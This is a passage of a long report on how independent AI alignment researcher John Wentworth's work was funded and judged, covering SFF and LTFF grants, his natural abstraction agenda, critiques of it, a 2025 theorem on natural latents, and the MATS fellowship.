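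MIRI's leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own earmarked donations, as it had already done for AI Impacts. It rejected both options and gave no public reason beyond its judgement that parting ways made the most sense. The second option would have cost MIRI little of its own money, so the decision probably involved more than the budget.

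Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and their colleagues therefore became independent researchers, when funding was much harder to get than it had been for Wentworth in 2019. Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the closure, and then on applications for grants and jobs. Just over a month after losing his job, he wrote on LessWrong that he had not yet found funding. He opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters make regular donations. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea of being paid directly by people who valued his work, instead of repeatedly justifying it in applications.

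Someone soon signed up for Demski's most expensive option, at $500 a month, and readers urged him to add higher ones, up to $10,000 a month. He would have needed about 33 supporters at $500 a month to match the LTFF's latest grant to Wentworth.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The most important alternative to the LTFF was the Tallinn-backed Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose giving grew while the LTFF was struggling. According to a copy of its home page kept by the Longterm Wiki, the SFF gave $16 million in 2022, $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The 2025 total is about as much as the LTFF has given away since 2017.

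More people were competing for funding, though. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) compared two rounds in which he evaluated applications for the SFF. In 2021, he ran out of good opportunities before he ran out of money. In 2024, there were more than twice as many applications, the quality was consistently higher, and nearly every organisation wanted to expand.

The SFF allocates grants through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A panel of "recommenders" evaluates the applications. For each applicant, each recommender draws a curve showing how the value of the next dollar depends on how much the applicant has already received. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving a little money to the applicant for whom that recommender values the next dollar most. The recommenders review the resulting grants, discuss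 their disagreements and revise their curves, and then the algorithm runs again. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs. The funder can also change the final amounts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theorist and a laboratory that tests AI models both apply. One recommender, who is enthusiastic about theory, values the theorist's first dollar at 10 points and the laboratory's at 6. Each value falls by one point for every $10,000 that applicant receives. If this recommender is the only one and has $80,000, the first $40,000 goes to the theorist, whose next dollar is then also worth 6 points. The two applicants split the remaining $40,000 equally, so the theorist gets $60,000 and the laboratory gets $20,000.

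Now the funder adds a sceptic with $40,000, who sees no value in the theory and gives everything to the laboratory. Once the laboratory has that $40,000, the enthusiast values its next dollar at only 2 points, so the enthusiast gives all $80,000 to the theorist. The sceptic has unintentionally increased the theorist's grant by $20,000. But if the sceptic directed the whole $120,000, the theorist would get nothing.

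This method suits unusual research, as the SFF intended, because one convinced recommender is enough. Under the LTFF's scoring, a 5 from an enthusiast and a 0 from a sceptic would average 2.5, which was too low for funding after July 2023. But the SFF's method depends heavily on which recommenders the funder chooses, and applicants can do little about that.

### The 2025 grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $258,000 for "general support of research led by John Wentworth", the first of the fund's recent grants to list him under his own name. He didn't have to tie the money to a single project, so the grant was close to the "sort of tenure" that Evan Hubinger had proposed in 2021, but without guaranteed renewal.

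Of the three groups of recommenders, the Main Track contributed $108,000 to Wentworth's total, the Freedom Track $120,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. The last $30,000 came from an artificial recommender that averages everyone's curves. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were two of the six people on the Main Track. So MIRI's leaders again helped to judge work of this kind, a year after closing their own team, although the published figures don't show how either of them rated Wentworth.

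Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell received most of their money before the round finished. The SFF lets selected people make early "speculation grants", which it deducts from the final amount. Wentworth received $200,000 this way, so the round added only $58,000. Lorell received $230,000 in total, including $130,000 in advance.

The same round supported other people and groups in agent foundations:

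| Recipient | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 |

These come to about $1.67 million, or 5% of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended. Eisenstat, who had also been a researcher at MIRI, did best. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) had listed $103,000 for him. MIRI and another charity, Ashgro, received his money between them in both years, so MIRI was still willing to give him some of the legal support that it had decided not to give the team.

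Neither Demski nor Garrabrant appears in either year's list. The lists may be incomplete, and a researcher could be paid through an organisation or by an anonymous donor. It is unclear who has paid the two since they left MIRI.

### Dependence on Lightcone

Wentworth's SFF money went to Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley charity that receives grants on behalf of researchers who have no organisation of their own. Lightcone also runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where Wentworth publishes. Its head, Habryka, wrote the LTFF's explanation of Wentworth's first grant in 2019.

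In its fundraiser for 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure asked for about $2 million to continue its existing work and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Most large funders could not support it. Lightcone said they still thought it was cost-effective but faced political or institutional constraints. The SFF, an exception, had recommended $1.31 million in 2025, although $500,000 of that depended on Lightcone finding other donors.

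Losing Lightcone as the charity to receive his grants would have been an inconvenience for Wentworth, since others do the same job, as the Good Forever Foundation did for Payor. Losing the forums would have been worse. Habryka promised to find a good home for LessWrong's existing posts, but he did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget. An archive would have preserved Wentworth's arguments but not the readership that criticised them and had helped him get funded in the first place. Lightcone survived, and by July 2026 it was launching a new funding platform.

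### What Wentworth's work cost

Wentworth received five grants totaling $495,000 through the LTFF's managers, and $258,000 from the SFF. Together these come to $753,000 over about six years, or $703,000 without the $50,000 that came from a private funder. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in each year from 2019 to 2023, so all of Wentworth's known grants together would have funded MIRI for about seven weeks in the year it spent least.

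The comparison is rough, and most of its flaws make Wentworth look too cheap relative to MIRI. MIRI's figure covers the whole organisation, including managers, offices and research unrelated to agent foundations, and MIRI has not published the agent foundations team's share. Wentworth's figure leaves out any non-public income, Lorell's grants, the LTFF's funding for the apprentice who worked with him, and the cost of running the forums. MIRI also funded part of his start through its 2019 summer programme, where he met the researchers who recommended him.

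The sums also do not measure what either side achieved. Still, the gap is so large that correcting for these problems would probably not close it. One person doing mathematics needs little equipment and few staff, so a single donor can keep the work going after an institution stops supporting it.

### Where the money was in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in 2026, while its managers expected far more money to enter the field. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that few others had paid for AI safety work when it began in 2017, but several funders now made many grants, and employees of AI companies had billions of dollars to give away. He and the other managers also thought they had better uses for their time.

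One of Parikh's reasons concerns independent researchers. He said that some of the grants that excited him most, including some to individuals, were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and he noticed that he was limiting what he would consider to suit the charity's operations. So a fund known for paying individuals had found it easier to pay organisations.

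The LTFF's successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. Individuals can apply at any time, and EA Funds is working on a faster process. But the fund expects most of its grants to be below $150,000, less than either of the LTFF's last two grants to Wentworth. It concentrates on early-stage projects and argues that the field most lacks organisations able to absorb money. That focus could suit a newcomer with a theory of abstraction better than someone in the seventh year of the same agenda.

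The LTFF's managers planned to send up to three-quarters of their remaining money through Lightcone's new platform. Habryka announced the platform in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), with rounds every three months and $15 million to $25 million expected in the first. It builds on the SFF's method, and funders can either choose evaluators to follow or pick projects themselves. Individuals can apply, and applicants do not need a speculation grant first. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, were among the first funders. The first recommendations were due by 22 October.

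This arrangement gives Habryka another role in the income of researchers who already depend on his forums. The platform has no mechanism for blocking other people's grants. He can refuse to handle a particular payment through Lightcone's own charity, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also continued its own rounds. The main round in its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* offered $14 million to $28 million and was open to work like Wentworth's. Three new rounds of $2 million to $4 million each were for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so they did not cover agent foundations. The results were to be announced between September and November, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

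Some donors sought out grants that larger funders would miss. *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) describes a scheme that gives chosen people, called regrantors, a budget to distribute as they see fit. The organisers wanted them to support projects that were too small or "too weird" for professional grantmakers, and considered controversial choices acceptable. A theorist with unusual ideas needs to persuade only one regrantor, but has to find one who is receptive to those ideas.

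Government money also arrived through the Alignment Project, for which Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners assembled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the institute announced 60 recipients. The project is broad enough to include theory, but it is unclear whether any of the 60 work on abstraction. An independent researcher would also compete with hundreds of universities and companies that have staff to help with applications.

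The AI Safety Fund, to which Tallinn also donated, has narrower aims. Leading AI companies and several philanthropists set it up in 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes support for the responsible development of the most advanced models and for standardised tests of their capabilities and safety. Those aims do not cover research on what an abstraction or an agent is, unless the applicant can turn it into a test of a current model.

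## Research agendas posted in public

Wentworth had several funders, but he kept his research plans together in public posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He used forum posts for nearly everything an academic would usually do through confidential grant proposals, journal articles and separate advertisements for collaborators. The posts also helped him get his next grant.

The posts are dated and still online, so anyone can compare what he promised with what he later reported.

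### The posts of 2020

Wentworth's first LTFF grant supported *Abstraction 2020*, a collection of 26 posts. He described it as research toward "a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency", but did not say on the collection's front page what he would finish or by when.

The titles suggest working notes more than a plan. One post reviews an academic definition of abstraction, two describe software called Trace, and another proposes rebuilding decision theory starting from abstraction. But the collection also includes "Abstraction = Information at a Distance", whose definition Wentworth kept.

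### Six months on the natural abstraction hypothesis

The next plan was much more definite. When Wentworth announced his project in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, in April 2021, he promised to spend at least six months on it and matched an experiment to each of the hypothesis's three parts:

- For abstractability, simulate a realistic physical system in detail and measure how much information about one part survives far away.
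- For human-compatibility, run the same kind of simulation and see whether the surviving information matches concepts that people recognise.
- For convergence, train a neural network on a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, and look for them inside the network.

A full table of probabilities would be far too large to use for the first two. For example, to work out what one chunk of a wooden chair reveals about another, someone might divide the chunk into 100 small patches that can each be in 10 states. The table would then need $10^{100}$ entries. Wentworth therefore needed fast algorithms before he could run the experiments, and after that a way to check whether a network had learned a given abstraction. He then planned to alternate between experiments and theorems until he had his "abstraction thermometer".

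A later reviewer complained that the post did not explain what would count as success or failure. The complaint is mostly fair. Wentworth did describe a final test, pointing the thermometer at the real world and seeing whether it returned recognisable objects, but nobody could run that test until the thermometer had been built.

That September, as promised, he posted an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which was more about his reasoning than his results. His first algorithm, which used linear approximations, had not worked. His main result was the telephone theorem, posted at the end of August. He argued that it would make the calculations easier, because information survives over long distances only when some quantity is exactly equal in two parts of a system. Finding such quantities means solving equations, which is hard but much easier than adding up $10^{100}$ possibilities.

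The six months produced a theorem but no major test of the hypothesis. A reader who reviewed the update praised Wentworth for following his plan and keeping people informed, but advised most people to wait for the final report.

### An invitation to prove selection theorems

Wentworth came closest to recruiting other researchers in his 2021 post on selection theorems. He said the programme offered many angles, so several researchers could work on it without duplicating each other's work. They would need strong theoretical skills but would not have to read the huge literature on alignment first. He expected good enough theorems to solve most of the hardest parts of the alignment problem.

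Some readers responded with work they had already done. One offered a paper on learning algorithms designed for slot-machine problems, where only the chosen action affects the payoff. The paper proves some results about how these algorithms behave when the payoff also depends on the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action.

The comments also helped correct misunderstandings. A draft summary posted there for the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised new research for the field, presented selection theorems mainly as a way to predict the properties of AI systems that people build. Wentworth replied that it missed the use he found more interesting, which was to learn what kind of thing human values are, since evolution selected humans too. The newsletter's writer revised the summary, then revised it again before publication after Wentworth pointed out that trained AI systems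 often have an internal state, which many coherence theorems rule out.

But few people responded to the invitation. A couple of years later, a reviewer still thought the post valuable but had seen little research on selection theorems since, and wondered whether the subject was too hard for the field at that stage. A few small groups did work on it, including the LTFF-funded project on modularity.

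### Forecasts in *The Plan*

At the end of 2021, Wentworth set out his overall agenda in *The Plan*. He would first clear up the basic confusions about agency, then build an AI that correctly learns human values and pursues them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate was that human-level AI was only 10 to 15 years away.

He based this optimism on a forecast that alignment research would change character within about five years. He thought researchers in 2021 did not even know which questions to ask, but would have a general roadmap and a set of tools by about 2026. He admitted that the five-year figure came from "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling. In the short term, he hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, so that engineers could use them for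 interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, while he moved on to other things.

Shorter AI timelines would not have changed his plan much. He thought he could assemble something in 18 to 24 months from whatever he understood by then, so he would keep working on theory until AI was about that far away.

In his 2022 update, he wrote that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He and another researcher had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but mostly failed. A "local" version of the calculation worked well on a network that generates images. He had spent much of the year on conferences and training other people.

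Wentworth still thought he was on schedule. He said that in 2021 he had privately estimated eight years, about three for the core theory and five for putting it into practice, and that he now thought seven remained. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slower. He noted that this pattern can mean a theory is losing touch with reality, but he considered the gap too small to worry about. One reader commented that this concern had been their first thought too.

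He also gave a 40% chance that within one or two years alignment researchers would mostly be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks. This did not happen, which he had considered the more likely outcome. Interpretability grew, but so did other research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and controlling untrusted models.

### The 2023 critique

The most thorough review of the agenda, *Natural Abstractions* (March 2023) by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, divided the hypothesis into nine smaller claims and examined the support for each. The three met Wentworth to check that they had understood him, showed him a draft, and wrote out full proofs of two of his theorems. Wentworth had said in one post that he would ignore some technical subtleties and hope a mathematician would clean them up later. Jenner, Lang and Chan were the first to do this for the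 telephone theorem, about a year and a half after he posted it.

Wentworth's conversations with the critics also brought mistakes to light. In his 2022 update, he had announced a proof about the details that remain random once a system's abstraction is known. It was supposed to show that these details follow a particularly manageable type of probability distribution, the exponential family, which includes the bell curve. By March he had told the critics that the proof was wrong, and he put the chance that the whole statement was false at 80%. Readers of the update could not have found the error, because he had not written up the proof.

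Jenner and colleagues also thought that the theory left out how minds represent information. They gave the example of a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. In information theory, a message and its encoded version contain the same information, but someone who has only the encoded version cannot use it. Two minds might therefore have "the same abstraction" according to the theorems and still be unable to understand each other. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had spent most of the previous month on this problem.

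He disagreed with the critics about the choice of variables. All his definitions require someone to divide the world into parts first, and the critics showed that the division can change the answer. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of some point, each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

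Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions because things mostly interact with their neighbours, so it would make no sense to define variables that mix five widely separated patches of space. Jenner was not convinced, since physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. The disagreement matters because if many divisions are reasonable, two minds could follow the theory perfectly and end up with different concepts.

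Another objection was that the theorems concerned infinite distances, while most useful abstractions apply at intermediate ones. For example, a gear's rotation speed is useful for making predictions a few feet away, but it is lost in the noise from another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and later in the discussion he admitted that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

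He also withdrew a claim he had made after the telephone theorem. He had called it "basically proven" that, for most physical systems, a short summary holds everything relevant far away. The critics pointed out that the theorem doesn't limit the length of the summary. He replied that he had been a bit overexcited and that his intuitions from physics had misled him.

Their complaint about experiments was harder to answer. Wentworth had called the hypothesis mainly empirical, and in April, September and December 2021 he had sounded optimistic about testing it soon. Almost two years after the first of those statements, there had been no major test. Academics were already studying whether different neural networks learn the same things, with mixed results. Researchers can often match up the internal representations of separate networks, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks with the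 same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, could still learn different representations in a different order.

Wentworth answered that he had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks the previous summer. He ran experiments to help him find the right theory, not to produce an impressive result that others would have to accept. He defended his informal proofs similarly, arguing that academics add formal detail even when it does not fit the problem because they have an incentive to make their work easy to defend. He preferred to wait until he knew which formalism was right.

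Jenner partly sympathized with this and admitted to adding such detail to his own papers, but he thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster. The failed proof is good evidence for Jenner's view, since writing a proof out carefully is one of the main ways to discover that it fails. Wentworth was probably right, though, that polishing theorems about infinite distances would have wasted time if he was about to replace them.

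Twelve days later, another reviewer was blunter, crediting Wentworth with good intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem but calling his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". One of the critics who wrote *Natural Abstractions* later regretted not stating their overall opinion more sharply, because Wentworth's posts had been "wildly more optimistic" than the critics were. The critic had wanted to correct many newcomers' overly optimistic view of the agenda, but by the time of this reflection people were discussing it much less anyway.

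Objections continued to appear on the forum. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) grew out of a conversation during an LTFF-funded fellowship, so the fund helped pay for both the agenda and criticism of it.

This kind of refereeing lets anyone read the objections alongside the replies, and Wentworth made several concessions he might not have made to an anonymous referee. But no editor could require him to fix anything before he published. The critics also had to volunteer a great deal of work, and they warned other researchers not to count on somebody doing the same for them.

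### Why abstraction stayed at the centre

Wentworth kept the same direction after the critique, but in the 2023 version of *The Plan* he gave a different kind of argument for working on abstraction. He now looked for problems that would block many different plans, rather than trying to make one particular plan succeed, because such problems would probably also block plans nobody had thought of yet. Similarly, someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which material would work, but would have needed good ways to measure electric fields and charges in any case.

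Wentworth's preferred approach was now to find the concepts inside an AI system, choose one that would make a good goal, and redirect the system's own problem-solving towards it. This requires knowing which parts of a network represent concepts. Researchers had tried single neurons and various combinations of them, but these often responded to several unrelated things. Many people concluded that networks are just messy. Wentworth thought researchers had picked the wrong units and that the right ones had to be discovered.

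Wentworth used information theory to illustrate the sort of mathematics he was hoping for. Suppose the designers of an electronic device ensure that the radio signal it leaks has zero correlation with the secret signal inside. If the secret is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can still tell whether the secret is 0. If the designers instead make the *mutual information* between the two signals zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the secret from the leak by any method. Wentworth wanted definitions of "abstraction" and "agent" that were equally robust.

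### The theorem of 2025

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. This work led to a September 2025 paper in which they thank the LTFF and the SFF for funding.

The paper concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe, but they may explain it with completely different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$, each of which must satisfy the mediation condition. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is a natural latent, meaning it also satisfies redundancy, $\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

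Suppose first that Alice's latent is natural. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal Alice's latent, so her latent is independent of itself given Bob's. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value once Bob's is known, which makes it a function of his.

For the other direction, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once $X_1$ is known, nothing left in it could depend on $X_2$. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also have chosen $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

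Real cases are rarely exact, so the paper includes a version that allows for errors. In its worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The median is nearly redundant because the second batch almost always has the same median as the first.

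The median fails to be redundant only when the coin is nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves much doubt about the first median only if the bias is between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. The probability of this is about 6%, and in that range the median is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

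The general theorem doubles this error, and concludes that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the median. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to improve the bound to 0.058. One way to do this is to write $M$ for the median of the first batch and $\Lambda$ for the bias:

$$H(M \mid \Lambda) = H(M \mid \Lambda, X_2) \le H(M \mid X_2) \approx 0.058$$

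The equality holds because, once the bias is known, the second batch gives no more information about the first. The inequality holds because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. The true value is about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times too high here, but it is still small enough to be useful.

The median is not a natural latent, because the two batches are still correlated given only that heads came up more often. The bias is approximately a natural latent, because either batch gives a good estimate of it.

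The paper addresses two of the 2023 objections by giving complete proofs and results that apply at finite distances with measurable errors. But it does not settle which variables to use, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. It also does not help with the unbreakable code, since Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's that would take too long to compute. The theorem gives conditions under which translation between two minds must be possible, but the paper contains no experiments, and whether human and AI concepts meet those conditions is still an empirical question, as it was in 2021.

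### The 2025 update and its readers

In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth called natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He and Lorell were looking for the next one but did not know what it would look like. By then, four of the five years he had allowed for a roadmap and a set of tools had passed.

The 2023 critics would have recognized several of the remaining problems. Natural latents show which information must pass between parts of a system, but not how a mind should represent it. They can identify temperature and volume as variables in a gas law, but not the law that relates them. Wentworth and Lorell understood even less about how trained networks store what they learn about the world.

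One reader complained that progress looked slow compared with Wentworth's own statements about how much time was left. In the 2024 update, Wentworth had written that he and Lorell would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. The reader, who had not followed the work closely since the summer of 2024, blamed the method. To this reader, Wentworth seemed to be jumping from a few examples to a general theory instead of studying many particular concepts and generalising slowly. For instance, the reader said, Wentworth treated a single tree and the category "tree" as the same sort of thing, although linguists distinguish them in introductory courses.

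A second reader thought there was no general theory to find, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. This reader guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had added as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. The first reader strongly disagreed with that guess and ranked Wentworth's alignment philosophy above most academic philosophy.

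Wentworth asked why almost every technical diagram consists of things joined by lines, and whether this format reflects something deep about the world. A reader suggested in a comment that it mostly reflects the limits of human readers. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. If that is right, the things people can draw are a biased sample of the things that exist, and a poor guide to what a more capable mind would use.

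Wentworth had also suggested that a theory of how networks learn would probably have to build on singular learning theory, which connects what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. A reader objected that the basic version of this theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting at once, whereas real training moves in small steps and can only find solutions it can build piece by piece. He estimated, without working it out properly, that finding a solution with 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place would take time exponential in 1,000. If training could build the same solution in pieces of at most 50 parts, the time would be exponential only in 50. The concepts a network learns may therefore depend on which ones it can reach gradually, which the 2025 theorem does not take into account.

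Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten people work full-time in the whole area. It names four of them, including Wentworth, Lorell and Sam Eisenstat, who has developed a separate theory of concepts called condensation.

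## The MATS mentorship programme and its theory streams

Wentworth did much of his teaching in the MATS fellowship. Each fellow joins a "stream", a group that works on a shared agenda under one mentor or a small team, so the subjects on offer depend on who is mentoring. Wentworth had a stream in three programmes in a row, from summer 2022 to summer 2023.

MATS began in late 2021 with a single mentor, Evan Hubinger, who had also argued for Wentworth's "sort of tenure" at the LTFF. According to *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, each participant wrote a post from a list Hubinger had picked, and he used the posts to decide who would go on to do research with a mentor. MATS originally stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" and now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security".

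### Growth, and the share of theory

| Programme | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 to 23 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 |

Theory's share of the programme has probably shrunk, though the figures are patchy. SERI, the Stanford group that then ran MATS, listed 17 mentors for winter 2022. At least four of them, or about 24%, worked on foundations (Wentworth, Nate Soares, Vanessa Kosoy and Andrew Critch). Two years later, MATS put six of its 38 mentors (16%) and 10 of its 77 fellows (13%) in a track called "AI agency". That track also covered cooperation between AI systems and how machines can learn human values, so agent foundations alone had fewer than 10 fellows.

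MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 687 of the 2,203 applicants for the summer 2026 programme ticked "Theory" as an interest, and that 36 of these received one of the 126 offers. But applicants could tick several interests, so many of the 36 may have joined a stream that runs experiments.

Interpretability was the subject of 52% of the fellows' presentations in winter 2023–24, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who ran the programme. They worried about this kind of concentration because they thought MATS, with about 60 fellows in a field of about 500 technical researchers, could unintentionally change what the whole field worked on.

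### Choosing mentors and fellows

MATS chooses mentors first and lets them choose the fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take 80. Twelve outside advisors scored the prospective mentors from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more, then picked some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied.

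Only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations. All but one of the applicants had scores from at least three advisors, so nearly every theorist who applied needed the approval of people from other fields. MATS tried to correct for this by giving extra attention to specialists' scores in neglected areas. It accepted six of the 15 applicants in the agency track, or 40%, close to its overall rate of 44%. It accepted seven of the 24 interpretability researchers, or 29%.

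MATS at first kept the advisors' names secret so that the advisors could be frank. After a commenter objected that outsiders could not judge a "chain of trust" from statistics about anonymous people, MATS named ten of the twelve. They included Adam Gleave, who had set a high bar for independent research as an LTFF manager, and Lawrence Chan, one of the three critics of Wentworth's agenda in 2023. A few people appear repeatedly as grantmakers, reviewers and gatekeepers, but neither Gleave's high bar nor Chan's criticism shows a bias against theory, and advisors mostly scored people in their own areas.

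Until 2026 each stream reviewed its own applicants, often using hard questions written by the mentor. In summer 2026 MATS centralised the early stages of selection. A language model screened out the weakest applications and graded the rest. After this, 804 people applied to particular streams, which ranked 189 of them. About 6% of the original applicants received an offer, compared with a 15% acceptance rate in winter 2023–24.

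These rankings are only a rough guide. In its own analysis of five cohorts, MATS (2026) found that applications explain only about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate their fellows. Scores on a general programming test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind of reference, much as it did at the LTFF.

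### Pay and extensions

Fellows in summer 2023 received $40 an hour. MATS then asked former fellows what they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50, and 35% would have taken part without pay. MATS settled on $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, for the following winter. Rocket and colleagues estimated that the cut made room for about 18 more fellows.

By mid-2026 the stipend was $1,250 a week. MATS also provided housing, lunches and dinners, an office in Berkeley or London, and $2,000 a week for computing. For summer 2027, MATS is offering $19,200 over 12 weeks, or $1,600 a week.

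The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows can then apply for a six-month extension, with the possibility of six more. During the extension, MATS arranges $7,680 a month for living costs and housing, or about $92,000 over a year. This is slightly more than Wentworth expected to earn in 2021, when he was already an established independent researcher. About 80% of those who apply for an extension get one. The LTFF funded 24% of applicants in 2023–24, but MATS's rate is higher partly because it has already rejected most people when they first applied to the programme.

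This arrangement suits theory better than the original three months did, but the mentor's opinion counts heavily in the decision to extend. A fellow who has lost faith in the mentor's agenda may find it awkward to ask for another six months.

The money comes partly from familiar places. In 2024 the donors included Open Philanthropy, the SFF and the LTFF.

### Wentworth's lessons

In summer 2022 Wentworth put his fellows into teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helped the others put their ideas into words and then wrote them up. He explained in *MATS Models* (2022) that hardly anyone is good at even two of theory, experiment and writing, so it is easier to find three specialists. He also thought three was about the most people who could work on the same thing at once without somebody just watching.

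The unusual third role came from Wentworth's view of how theory is developed, in which the hard step is turning a vague picture into mathematics. He credited Soares with the claim that at most two people can work on this step, and that the second should only help. The helper asks for examples and repeats the idea back, but does not suggest improvements, because another idea can easily displace a half-formed one.

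The fellows practised this in pairs. In Wentworth's example, a host wants to get ten guests to a party. Each guest could be doing any number of things that night, so the host has to send all ten the same time and place. The general claim is that steering the world into an unlikely state requires many actions that "point in the same direction". The pair then tries to write this as a formal statement and "wiggles" it, checking that whatever can vary in the mathematics can also vary in the story. The helper in each pair demands concrete examples throughout, and Wentworth found that almost no one was insistent enough.

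Other exercises were closer to his own research. Fellows wrote down everything they could think of about the systems that selection processes produce, as material for selection theorems. About 15 people also built a "game tree" of alignment, a huge nested list of strategies, the ways each would fail, possible repairs, and the ways the repairs would fail. Many complained that the list was unmanageable.

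Wentworth hoped the tree would save newcomers the years he thought most of them spent on dead ends before finding the problems that every strategy runs into. His evidence was that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all arrived by very different routes at ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI system's concepts to human ones. That is decent evidence that the problem matters. Fellows arriving at the same problem would be much weaker evidence, because Wentworth was guiding them and already expected them to end up there.

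The next programme had a longer training period, which a participant named Rohan recorded day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022). The group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. One task was to imagine a computer that finishes any program instantly, and write a program for it that works out a bacterium's goals from a physical description. The aim was to find the steps that nobody knows how to write even with unlimited computing power. Rohan could not get far enough in the task to hit an interesting obstacle.

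Rohan came away preferring theory and writing to experiment, and found it very useful to try to define the boundary of an agent mathematically. In the experiment week, participants had to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then study how its behaviour changed as its parameters changed. The week went badly for several of them, and some got almost nowhere.

Wentworth replied that many exercises had needed more time, but that the only one he had really botched was the conjecture workshop. Participants wrote a formal definition of some concept and stopped there, so they "didn't have an actual claim". A conjecture also needs some further property that follows from the definition. Getting from a concept of agency to a selection theorem takes the same step, so it is a pity that this workshop failed.

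Wentworth thought that training researchers like him would take more like a year than a few weeks, with far more technical study and long practice on famous hard problems. He had spent at least a month each trying to solve several problems that were unsolved at the time, including the Collatz conjecture and fast integer factoring.

### How he judged projects

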